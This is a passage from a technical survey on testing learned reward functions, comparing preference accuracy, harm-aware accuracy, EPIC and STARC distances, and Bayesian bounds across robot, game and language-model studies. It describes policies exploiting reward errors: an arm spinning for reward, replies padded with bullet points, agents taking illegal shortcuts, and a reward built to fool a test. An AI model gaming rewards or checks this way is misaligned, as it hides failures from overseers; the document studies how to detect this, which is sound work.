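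Accuracy predicts training results better if the test pairs cover what the policy has to learn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, 2025) built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering customs, values, safety and idioms. They trained policies on 17 reward models and tested them on cultural tasks. Accuracy on the new benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a set of general questions translated into many languages, explained less than 10%.

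The better result may partly reflect shared biases, because GPT-4o helped write and translate the benchmark's prompts and also graded the policies on two of the three cultural tasks. Any errors it makes about a culture could affect both scores in the same way. Even so, the large contrast between the benchmarks supports the earlier advice to take test trajectories from the setting where the reward will be used.

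### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two *generative* reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

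The reward models' explanations differed more than their choices. A reward model might prefer the kinder of two replies to an upset user but justify the choice by that reply's bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as the share of correct choices whose explanation misses the real reason. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, the share was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on a reward model that responds to bullet points can earn more reward by adding them, without making its replies any kinder.

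The paper then compares accuracy with a stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the explanation is right too. The table shows how well each measure predicted the average performance of the trained policies. The paper does not give the number of reward models, but its published scores reproduce the correlations if there were seven. The last two columns give the correlations recalculated without RRM-32B.

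| Benchmark | Accuracy | Stricter score | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy is a weak predictor in this comparison mostly because of one reward model. Among the other six, it predicted performance fairly well, though less well than the stricter score. The exception is still a problem for someone choosing a reward model, because that model ruined the policy and its accuracy gave no warning.

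The correlation of 0.37 is imprecise because it comes from only seven reward models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Two of the seven came from the researchers' own method, which trains a reward model to give explanations that match the references, so the stricter score measures what those two were trained to do. An independent test with more reward models would be better evidence that checking explanations predicts training results.

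*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user, has the same problem. Its ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their results in best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with their results in PPO training. Ma, Gao and colleagues call the relationship strong, but a random ordering of six models would match or exceed 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did beat two earlier ones for personal preferences, but none of these figures would justify choosing a reward model on its score alone.

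### Errors that do no harm

Some reward errors lower accuracy without making the trained policy any worse. Shang and colleagues explain why by analysing *policy gradient* methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. These methods make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case they consider, where no two responses share any features, the push on a response y is

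$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y)-\bar r\big]$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, $\hat r(y)$ is the learned reward for y, and $\bar r$ is the policy's average learned reward.

Suppose the average reward is 2.0 and a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order, scoring them 0.5 and 0.9. Both scores are below average, so training makes both responses less likely and the mistake does not matter. Errors about responses that the policy almost never gives (π(y) close to zero) also have little effect.

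This protection weakens with longer training. The proof's guarantee holds only if the misjudged responses are rare enough at the start, and the probability it allows them shrinks exponentially with training time. The analysis also covers only a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. The robots acted over many steps, and the spinning arm could earn a little more reward with every increase in speed, so training could gradually lead the arm to behaviour that was rare at the start.

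An error in the reward model can even speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training pushes each response's probability up or down by an amount proportional to that probability times the gap between the response's reward and the average. This product is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response gains probability much faster at first, and the policy can get stuck on it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average falls to −0.98. The product for the best response is then about 0.02, while the mediocre one becomes less likely. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough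 at the start. If the two responses have similar features, however, learning the mediocre one may help the policy learn the best one.

A reward that ranks every pair correctly can also train a policy badly. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting a second condition. A response was fully correct only if it followed both. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only when the response followed both. The half-point reward never ranks an incorrect response above a correct one, so its accuracy is perfect on every pair that the true reward distinguishes. But when one instruction was much easier than the other, the policy trained on the half-point reward sometimes learned only the easy one, while the policy trained on the all-or-nothing reward learned both. When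 the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither is always better.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design *harm-aware accuracy*. It counts a pair as correct if the worse response scores below either the better response or the policy's average:

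$$\hat r(y^-)<\max\{\hat r(y^+),\,\bar r\}$$

If a policy's sampled responses have an average reward of 2.0, a reward model that scores the better response 1.2 and the worse one 1.5 passes on harm-aware accuracy, because the worse response is below average and training will discourage it. A reward model that scores them 2.3 and 2.6 fails. Because the average depends on the policy, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

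One study trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, left out of training, stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to lower regret. Giving less weight to unlikely responses did not consistently help. All the correlations in the main experiment were below 0.4 and some were negative, so even harm-aware accuracy is a poor substitute for training a policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the results than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts.

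Harm-aware accuracy can also miss a serious error. If the better response in the example above is the best one available, its score of 1.2 means that training will make the policy less likely to produce it, yet the pair counts as correct. A reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%. Ordinary accuracy should therefore be reported alongside harm-aware accuracy.

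The policies in these five papers had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. A more capable policy might find errors that these did not.

### The case for measuring accuracy

A strong argument for preference accuracy is that it takes much less computation to measure than policy return. Testing 20 candidate rewards by return in ten environments, with five random seeds each, would require training 1,000 policies. Collecting 500 ranked trajectories takes some work, but a developer can then use them to test every candidate without further training. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses such a set for tasks where training is especially slow, including giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient over 5,760 steps. For one version of this task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a description of the goals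 had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the true reward. A reward learned from the same model's judgements of imagined trajectories reached 0.85. If there were no ties, these correlations correspond to accuracies of about 64% and 93%, a difference large enough to decide which reward to try first.

A ranking also covers behaviour that a trained policy never shows. The reward with 0.2% accuracy at the start of this section leads to perfect behaviour as long as the best trajectory is available. If a closed door blocks that trajectory, the policy will choose the worst of the other 999. This reward would get a perfect score on a return test in the original environment but fail an accuracy test.

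Return depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward, as the HalfCheetah result shows. The September 2026 paper also distinguishes its aim of producing rewards that match people's goals from that of producing rewards that train policies well. If a developer wants a reward to sort or filter existing trajectories, accuracy on those trajectories measures success directly, and no policy is needed.

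But most people who learn a reward intend to train an agent on it, and for that a good ranking of ordinary trajectories is not enough. The paper limits its argument to trajectory sets that are large and diverse enough. As the last section noted, its own 500 trajectories probably include little behaviour that exploits errors in a learned reward. The robot experiments suggest that the lack of such behaviour matters more than the number of pairs.

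A sensible compromise is to use preference accuracy to discard poor candidate rewards and then train policies on the few that remain. Trajectories from those policies should go back into the accuracy test. A developer who cannot train any policies can still report accuracy, but should not present it as evidence that a policy trained on the reward will behave well.

### Reading the two results together

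In this table, "high" and "low" are relative to the maximum achievable with noisy labels for accuracy, and to the return of a policy trained on the true reward for return.

| Accuracy | True return | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The reward works for this policy in these environments. A stronger optimiser or a new environment could still expose an error. |
| High | Low | The policy has probably reached behaviour that the test pairs did not cover, as the spinning arm did. Training may also have failed, or the reward model may not suit this policy. |
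| Low | High | The errors may concern behaviour that the policy never has to choose between, such as two bad responses. The environment may also be too easy, or the labels too noisy. The reward could fail if the best option becomes unavailable. |
| Low | Low | The reward is probably wrong about important behaviour. Check the labels and collect better data before training more policies. |

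## Finding the cause of a failed test

A policy trained on the learned reward may do badly in a held-out environment where a policy trained on the true reward does well. The cause could be a wrong learned reward, a failed training run, or both. The quickest check is to score both policies with the learned reward, in the same environment and from the same start states.

If the bad policy has the higher learned return, the learned reward is wrong, because it ranks two real behaviours in the wrong order. If the good policy has the higher learned return, policy training failed, because the algorithm did not find the higher-scoring behaviour.

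Tien and colleagues ran this check on the robot arm that spun instead of reaching its target. The spinning policy had an average learned return of 44.988, compared with 3.395 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the reward was at fault. For HalfCheetah, the diagnosis depended on how many comparisons the reward had learned from:

| Training pairs | Learned return of learned-reward policy | Learned return of true-reward policy | Success of learned-reward policy |
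|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 40% |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 65% |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 33% |

The success rates in the first and last rows are similar, but for different reasons. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was wrong, so more policy training would not have helped. The run with 52,326 pairs failed during policy training, which collecting more comparisons would not have fixed.

The learned reward may still be wrong even if it scores the good policy above the one that failed the test, because a better algorithm might find bad behaviour that outscores both. To check this, a tester can continue training the good policy on the learned reward. If its true return falls while its learned return rises, the reward is faulty too. Comparing scores seed by seed also helps, because an average can mix failed runs with runs that exploited the reward.

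### How far the policy has moved

A learned reward can fail in two main ways, which Amin and colleagues treat as separate failures. It may depend on the wrong feature, or it may give arbitrary values to inputs unlike its training data. The second is more likely if the policy has moved far from that data.

Tien and colleagues measured this by taking 50 trajectories from the reward's training data and 50 from the trained policy. They trained a classifier to tell which set each state-action pair came from. If the policy behaves as in the data, the classifier can only guess. Its log-odds give an estimate of the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence,

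$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where p is the distribution of state-action pairs in the reward's training data and q is the distribution under the policy. A divergence of 4.7 means that the classifier typically gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the correct set. A divergence of 45.7 means odds of billions to one. Fifty trajectories can't justify such odds, so a value that large shows only that the two sets hardly overlap.

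Even a good policy diverges from data that contain a lot of random behaviour, so the tester should also measure the divergence for a policy trained on the true reward and use it as a baseline.

### Which inputs drive the score

A saliency map shows how much the learned reward would change if each input changed slightly. For rewards that take a list of numbers, Tien and colleagues calculated the derivative of the reward with respect to each input at every step of a trajectory. They also recorded how widely each input varied, because an input with a small derivative can still change the reward a lot if its range is large. In the reaching task, the derivative for the arm's angular velocity was only slightly positive, but that velocity had a very large range when the arm was spinning.

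In the feeding task, the derivative of the learned reward with respect to the signed difference between spoon and mouth stayed positive. With a correct reward, the derivative would have changed sign once the spoon passed the mouth.

For rewards that take images as input, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region at a time and recorded the change in the predicted reward. With this method, they found that the reward for Seaquest relied on the score display. They also tried several more elaborate methods, including Shapley values, which performed poorly in their setting.

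Saliency maps cannot show how a policy will behave. In the two-goal grid described earlier, the learned reward depended on the wrong cue, yet policies trained on it did well. Potential shaping can also make a harmless reward look faulty, as with the bonus for entering cell 4 of the five-cell corridor.

A map can also make a faulty reward look sound. The feeding reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, so a tester who sees that it does might not notice that the reward uses the distance wrongly. A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes to the trajectory shown.

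Saliency is best for suggesting a hypothesis, which then needs a separate test. Michaud and colleagues tested theirs with images they built by hand. Another test is to remove the suspect input, relearn the reward and train a new policy.

### Distractors, label noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues also varied the possible causes one at a time. They first tested *distractor features*, inputs that the true reward does not use. In the reaching task, these include joint angles and angular velocities. Removing them all greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the main error involved an input that the true reward also uses.

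They then simulated four imperfect judges. One chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one answered wrongly 10% of the time. Noisy labels led to much worse policies, while test accuracy stayed high. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the reward's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

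Next, they hid information about the food from the reward network in the feeding task. The robot then brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward network had this information. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the set-ups evidently differed.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So even if a policy succeeds when trained on the true reward, a tester can't conclude that the same inputs are enough to learn a reward.

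In the scratching task, the network had all the relevant measurements but failed to combine them. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. More data and a larger network did not solve the problem. Adding a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

The table shows how these changes affected the divergence between the policy's behaviour and the reward's training data.

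| Task | Possible cause | Divergence without it | Divergence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | distractor features | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Feeding | distractor features | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Feeding, with distractors | noisy labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | noisy labels | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reaching, 7,140 pairs | noisy labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reaching, 52,326 pairs | noisy labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |
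| Feeding | hidden food | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Scratching | no "scratched" input | 8.6 | 15.6 |

The divergence rose in six of the eight comparisons, but several of the differences are small. A large divergence is a useful warning, but the reward may still be at fault when the divergence is small.

### Comparing two rewards with EPIC

When the true reward is known, a tester can also compare it with the learned reward directly, without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance mentioned in the last section. Calculating it takes two steps:

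1. Remove the shaping from each reward by calculating

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random and independent of each other.

2. Choose a set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on it. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

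In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 on cell 4, shaping adds a false bonus of 9 to the reward for moving from cell 3 to cell 4. If all five cells are equally likely, the other three terms in the first step are −7.38, −1.8 and +0.18, so the total is 0 and the bonus disappears.

Two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71. On the states that policies visited, the larger reward network in the last section had a distance of 0.707 from the true reward, about the same as an uncorrelated reward.

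Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward's values. K is large if either reward's best policy makes some transition much more often than that transition appears in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, the bound guarantees nothing. With adequate coverage, the bound holds under any dynamics, including those of untested environments.

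However, the bound is very loose. In the five-cell corridor with two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 50, so the distance is multiplied by 8,000 and by the size of the reward. EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret, so a large distance does not prove that the learned reward will cause any.

### The choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards and designed a fifth, called Mirage, to defeat the test. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the true returns of retrained policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

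| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
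| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance was associated with a good policy in both mazes, whichever coverage distribution the researchers used. Mirage looked almost perfect on transitions from the random policy and from the expert, because neither often visited the remote spot. Its flaw showed up on transitions from a mixture of the two, which reached that spot more often because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions made it stray from the direct path.

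Coverage can also be too broad for a learned reward. The first step of EPIC pairs states at random, so it includes impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned reward's values for such transitions are likely to be arbitrary. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw transitions that are at least close to possible. DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did in two simulated tasks, but it assumes the dynamics will stay similar after deployment.

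### STARC and the effect of the dynamics

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the dynamics fully into account. The steps are:

1. *Canonicalise.* Choose any fixed policy π, such as a random one, and calculate for every state and action

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of action a under policy π is the gain in expected return from taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. It removes the effect of shaping and averages over the possible next states.

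2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays as it is.

3. *Measure the distance* between the two normalised rewards, for example the ordinary Euclidean distance.

A STARC distance between the learned reward and the true reward gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. Switching from A to B can lower the true return by at most a constant times the distance, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. The distance is therefore zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

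Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound because it depends on the size of the reward's values rather than on the range of possible returns. On the nearly dry floor described earlier, reward B gives 199 for a rare slip. Every policy earns the same return there under rewards A and B, but EPIC's bound is much looser for B because its values are far larger.

A STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to calculate it. For example, the distance between rewards A and B is zero on the slippery floor and the maximum on the dry one. The tester should therefore use the dynamics of the held-out environment, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. The EPIC distance between the two rewards would be above zero even on the slippery floor, which helps when the new dynamics are unknown.

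In small random environments, with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The result is harder to use in large environments, where the distance must be estimated from samples. In the reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a tester could not have used a fixed threshold to decide whether a reward passes.

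*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances for testing on stored data when the true reward is available.

The reward treated as the true one may also need checking. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), language models wrote rewards for simulated robots. In a scratching task, one policy trained on such a reward scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A small distance between a learned reward and the benchmark's reward would therefore not have shown that the learned reward was good.

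### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause suggests a remedy and a test of whether it worked:

| Result of the checks | Probable cause | Remedy | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good policy has the higher learned return | failed policy training | more steps or different settings | retrain on the same frozen reward |
| An irrelevant input drives the score | correlated features | remove the input, or add data that break the correlation | accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed, then return |
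| The policy visits states missing from the data | too little coverage | label trajectories from those states, or average several reward networks | return of new policies |
| The reward lacks information that the judge used | hidden causal feature | add a sensor or a feature | return with the new input |
| The reward fails only under new dynamics | reward ambiguity | demonstrations from more environments | return in environments not used so far |

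The evidence for ensembles and for more environments came earlier, from McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment and Rolland and colleagues' proof.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem of correlated features and tested a fix. They made colour coincide with size in the training pairs, so that a judge always preferred, for example, a large red box to a small blue one, and then swapped the colours in the test. To fix the problem, they had the judge add a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents trajectories, and training makes differences along that direction explain the choice. This improved accuracy under shift by a factor of up to 1.5 and policy performance on new tasks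 by a factor of up to 2, but the method depends on judges giving their real reasons.

Reward models for language models can also learn the wrong rule. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out from lists such as four fruits and one other food. The model appeared to learn to pick whatever was not a fruit, and it often did no better than chance on other categories. A model also trained on unlabelled examples from the new categories learned the correct rule.

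Choosing the comparisons carefully can help when the data come from a fixed collection of trajectories. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, so the learned reward may favor calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

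IMPEC, a method from Chen and colleagues, picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would reveal most about the reward, then finds that place by asking for comparisons. Placing a trajectory in a list of 50 takes about six comparisons and yields 50 labels. With the same number of comparisons, average return in a task with lava rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0, because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Every method did badly at the task of going to a particular door. The experiments used five seeds, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method may also be sensitive to noise, since one wrong answer early in the search can produce many wrong labels.

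The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly targets demonstrations, looking for features that the existing ones leave uncertain and requesting new demonstrations to clarify those features. A language model first rules out irrelevant objects, such as a fork on the table. In simulation, the targeted demonstrations improved the learned reward.

Ellis and colleagues instead choose comparisons whose answers should make the remaining candidate rewards agree on behaviour in the environment where the reward will be used. They report that this improves on the standard selection method by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

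Tien and colleagues tried two plausible remedies, and both failed. In the first, they repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons between these and the existing data, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds the reward still had a very low test error, and the policy still performed poorly. In the second, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a classifier classified the policy's behaviour as outside the training data. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well as those in the reward.

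## Testing when the true reward is unknown

The company that wants to send its coffee robot into offices cannot calculate a run's true return there, because nobody has written down everything the people in those offices want. It has three partial substitutes. People can compare runs, instruments can record events such as spills and collisions, and a program can score each run with many rewards that all fit the training data.

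### What people and instruments can miss

People can recognise bad behaviour that nobody defined in advance, but only if they can see it. A video of the scratching robot in the last section might not have shown how hard it was pressing on the patient's arm. Behaviour can also look better than it is. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) includes a game of Beam Rider, a space shooter, in which the player moved and fired constantly but tried to miss. That game scored 176 points, compared with 1,092 for a serious attempt. A judge who only glanced at the two might see little difference.

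Instrument readings are precise but cover only what someone chose to measure. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write rewards for a car in a racing game. The goal was to win races with good sportsmanship, which has no agreed numerical definition. The researchers measured how long each car was in contact with others. They also had to measure time off the track, because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. They ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance. This makes the averages steadier but discards the worst races, which a safety test would need.

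In that study, when a person commented on the best agent after each round, all ten runs of the design process ended with an agent that stayed within the limits for contact and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three out of ten runs did.

### A blind comparison of optimised behaviour

A practical test combines human judgement with measured outcomes:

1. Freeze the learned reward and train new policies on it in each held-out environment, with several seeds.
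2. Choose policies to compare them with, such as the one now in use or one that copies the demonstrations. Run all of them from the same start states.
3. Pick some runs at random. Add the runs with the highest learned return and those that plausible rewards score most differently, but report these separately.
4. Remove anything that identifies the policy, put each pair in random order and show it to at least two people who had no part in the training. Include readings they can't see for themselves, such as contact force. Let them answer "no difference" or "both unacceptable".
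5. Compare their answers with the learned reward's ranking of the same pairs. Report the disagreements for each environment and describe the worst ones.

Hiding the source matters because developers may favour the policy they have just trained. Without the "both unacceptable" option, a policy could win every comparison by being slightly less dangerous than a bad alternative.

When the learned reward gives one run a higher score but people consistently prefer the other, the reward is probably wrong about that pair. This is the same check as in the last section, with human judges in place of the true reward.

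Suppose the company compares its new policy with the old one in ten offices, using ten pairs from each office. The learned reward scores the new policy higher in all 100 pairs, and people disagree in 20. If the disagreements are spread evenly, inconsistent judging could explain many of them. If nine come from the one office with a glass table, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because at a 20% disagreement rate the probability of nine or more disagreements in ten pairs is about four in a million.

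### How many comparisons are enough

In the Gran Turismo study, ten people who knew the game compared agents without knowing which reward had produced them. People agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs. A vision-language model agreed with people on 74.1% when it had both video and driving data, but on only 63.0% with video alone.

The paper treats 78.5% as the upper limit for the model. This is too low because both people can make mistakes, as the section on preference accuracy explains. If their errors were random and equally common, each person would be right about 88% of the time and the model about 82%. But people may also disagree because they have different ideas of sportsmanship, in which case no single ranking is correct. Asking judges for a short reason would help separate these explanations.

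Ma and colleagues also used preferences to avoid training policies on poor rewards. In each round the language model wrote ten rewards, and a program kept the five that best matched the preferences collected so far, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To test this filter, the researchers calculated the coefficient from preference sets of different sizes and checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the vision-language model preferred. The coefficient was clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. The main experiment collected at most 40 (ten per round for up to four rounds), so the filter probably contributed little, as the researchers acknowledge.

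The figure of 100 comes from one game, with a model as the judge, so it is not a general threshold. The coefficient was also calculated from preferences among the 400 it was used to predict, which may have made it look more useful than it was. But very small sets are risky in any setting. If the pairs are independent, a reward that ranks them at random has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, and less than a 0.01% chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right.

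### Scores from simulated users

Researchers in human-robot interaction often test reward learning on simulated users, whose true reward they know. They commonly measure how well the robot has learned that reward by the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two are proportional. But this cosine can be high when the robot behaves badly and low when it behaves well.

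For example, a delivery robot's user might value each parcel delivered at 1 and each metre driven across a flower bed at −0.1. A path around the flowers carries no penalty.

| Learned weights (parcel, flowers) | Cosine | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, +0.1 | 0.98 | drives back and forth across the flowers |
| 1, −1 | 0.77 | delivers the parcels and goes round the flowers |

Measuring the flower bed in centimetres would raise the first cosine to almost exactly 1 without changing the robot's behaviour at all.

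Regret, another common measure, does depend on behaviour, but only in the environments tested. In a yard without flowers, both rewards would have zero regret. Simulated users also tend to make the task easier than real users. The simulated users' true reward usually depends only on features the robot already has, and their mistakes follow the formula the learner assumes. A method's success with them is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what a particular person wants.

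### Bayesian reward inference

The third substitute for the true reward is a set of plausible rewards. *Bayesian reward inference* starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates it with the data:

$$P(R\mid\text{choices})\propto P(R)\prod_{\text{choices}}P(\text{choice}\mid R)$$

Suppose two rewards start out equally likely to be the true one. A person compares two trajectories and picks the one that scores one point higher than the other under the first reward but one point lower under the second. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of this choice is 73% if the first reward is true and 27% if the second is. Because the rewards started out equally likely, these are also their new probabilities. After three such choices, the first reward has a probability of 95%.

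When there are many candidate rewards, a program can draw a random sample of them in proportion to these probabilities, calculate a policy's return under each one, and take the value that 95% of the returns exceed. This value is a *lower-tail bound* on the return. If the assumptions behind the probabilities are correct, there is a 95% chance that the true return is at least this high.

Earlier Bayesian methods for demonstrations had to solve a whole planning problem for each candidate. In Atari games, Brown and colleagues estimate, a single sample would have taken more than ten hours. Their method, Bayesian REX, replaces demonstrations with ranked trajectories, so testing a candidate requires only comparing sums. It works as follows:

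1. A neural network learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, or features, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The program starts with random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the new weights explain the rankings better, it accepts them. If they explain the rankings worse, it sometimes accepts them anyway, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are.
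3. To evaluate a policy, the program adds up the features over each of 100 runs and averages the sums. Multiplying this average by each set of weights gives the policy's return under each sampled reward.

Sampling 100,000 rewards this way took about five minutes on a laptop. The weight vector always has length 1, so the bounds can rank policies but do not predict game scores.

### Breakout and Enduro

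The researchers gave the method 12 mediocre games of Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and calculated bounds for six policies. Policies A to D came from different stages of training on the true score. The fifth was trained on the most probable learned reward. The sixth never releases the ball, so it neither loses nor scores.

| Policy | True score | Mean learned return | Lower-tail bound | Bound after two more ranked games |
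|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The policy that never releases the ball has a mean learned return about three times that of policy D. The bound corrects most of this error by ranking that policy below B, C and D, but still ranks it above A, even though A scores some points and it scores none.

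The bound also puts by far the best policy last. The best of the 12 games had scored only 32 points, so the data contained no examples of a player hitting the top layers of bricks. As the researchers point out, the rankings could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. A low bound can mean that a policy is bad or just that it is unlike the data, and people can tell which. When the researchers added one game from the best policy, ranked above all 12, and one from the policy that never releases the ball, ranked below them, the new bounds put all six policies in the correct order.

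In Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking, the bounds ranked seven policies perfectly without any extra data. The highest bound, 547.5, went to a policy with a true score of 496.7, and the lowest, −31.7, went to one that pressed no buttons and scored 0. The method also ranked four games of Enduro played by a person in a sensible order, placing last the one in which the player deliberately rammed other cars.

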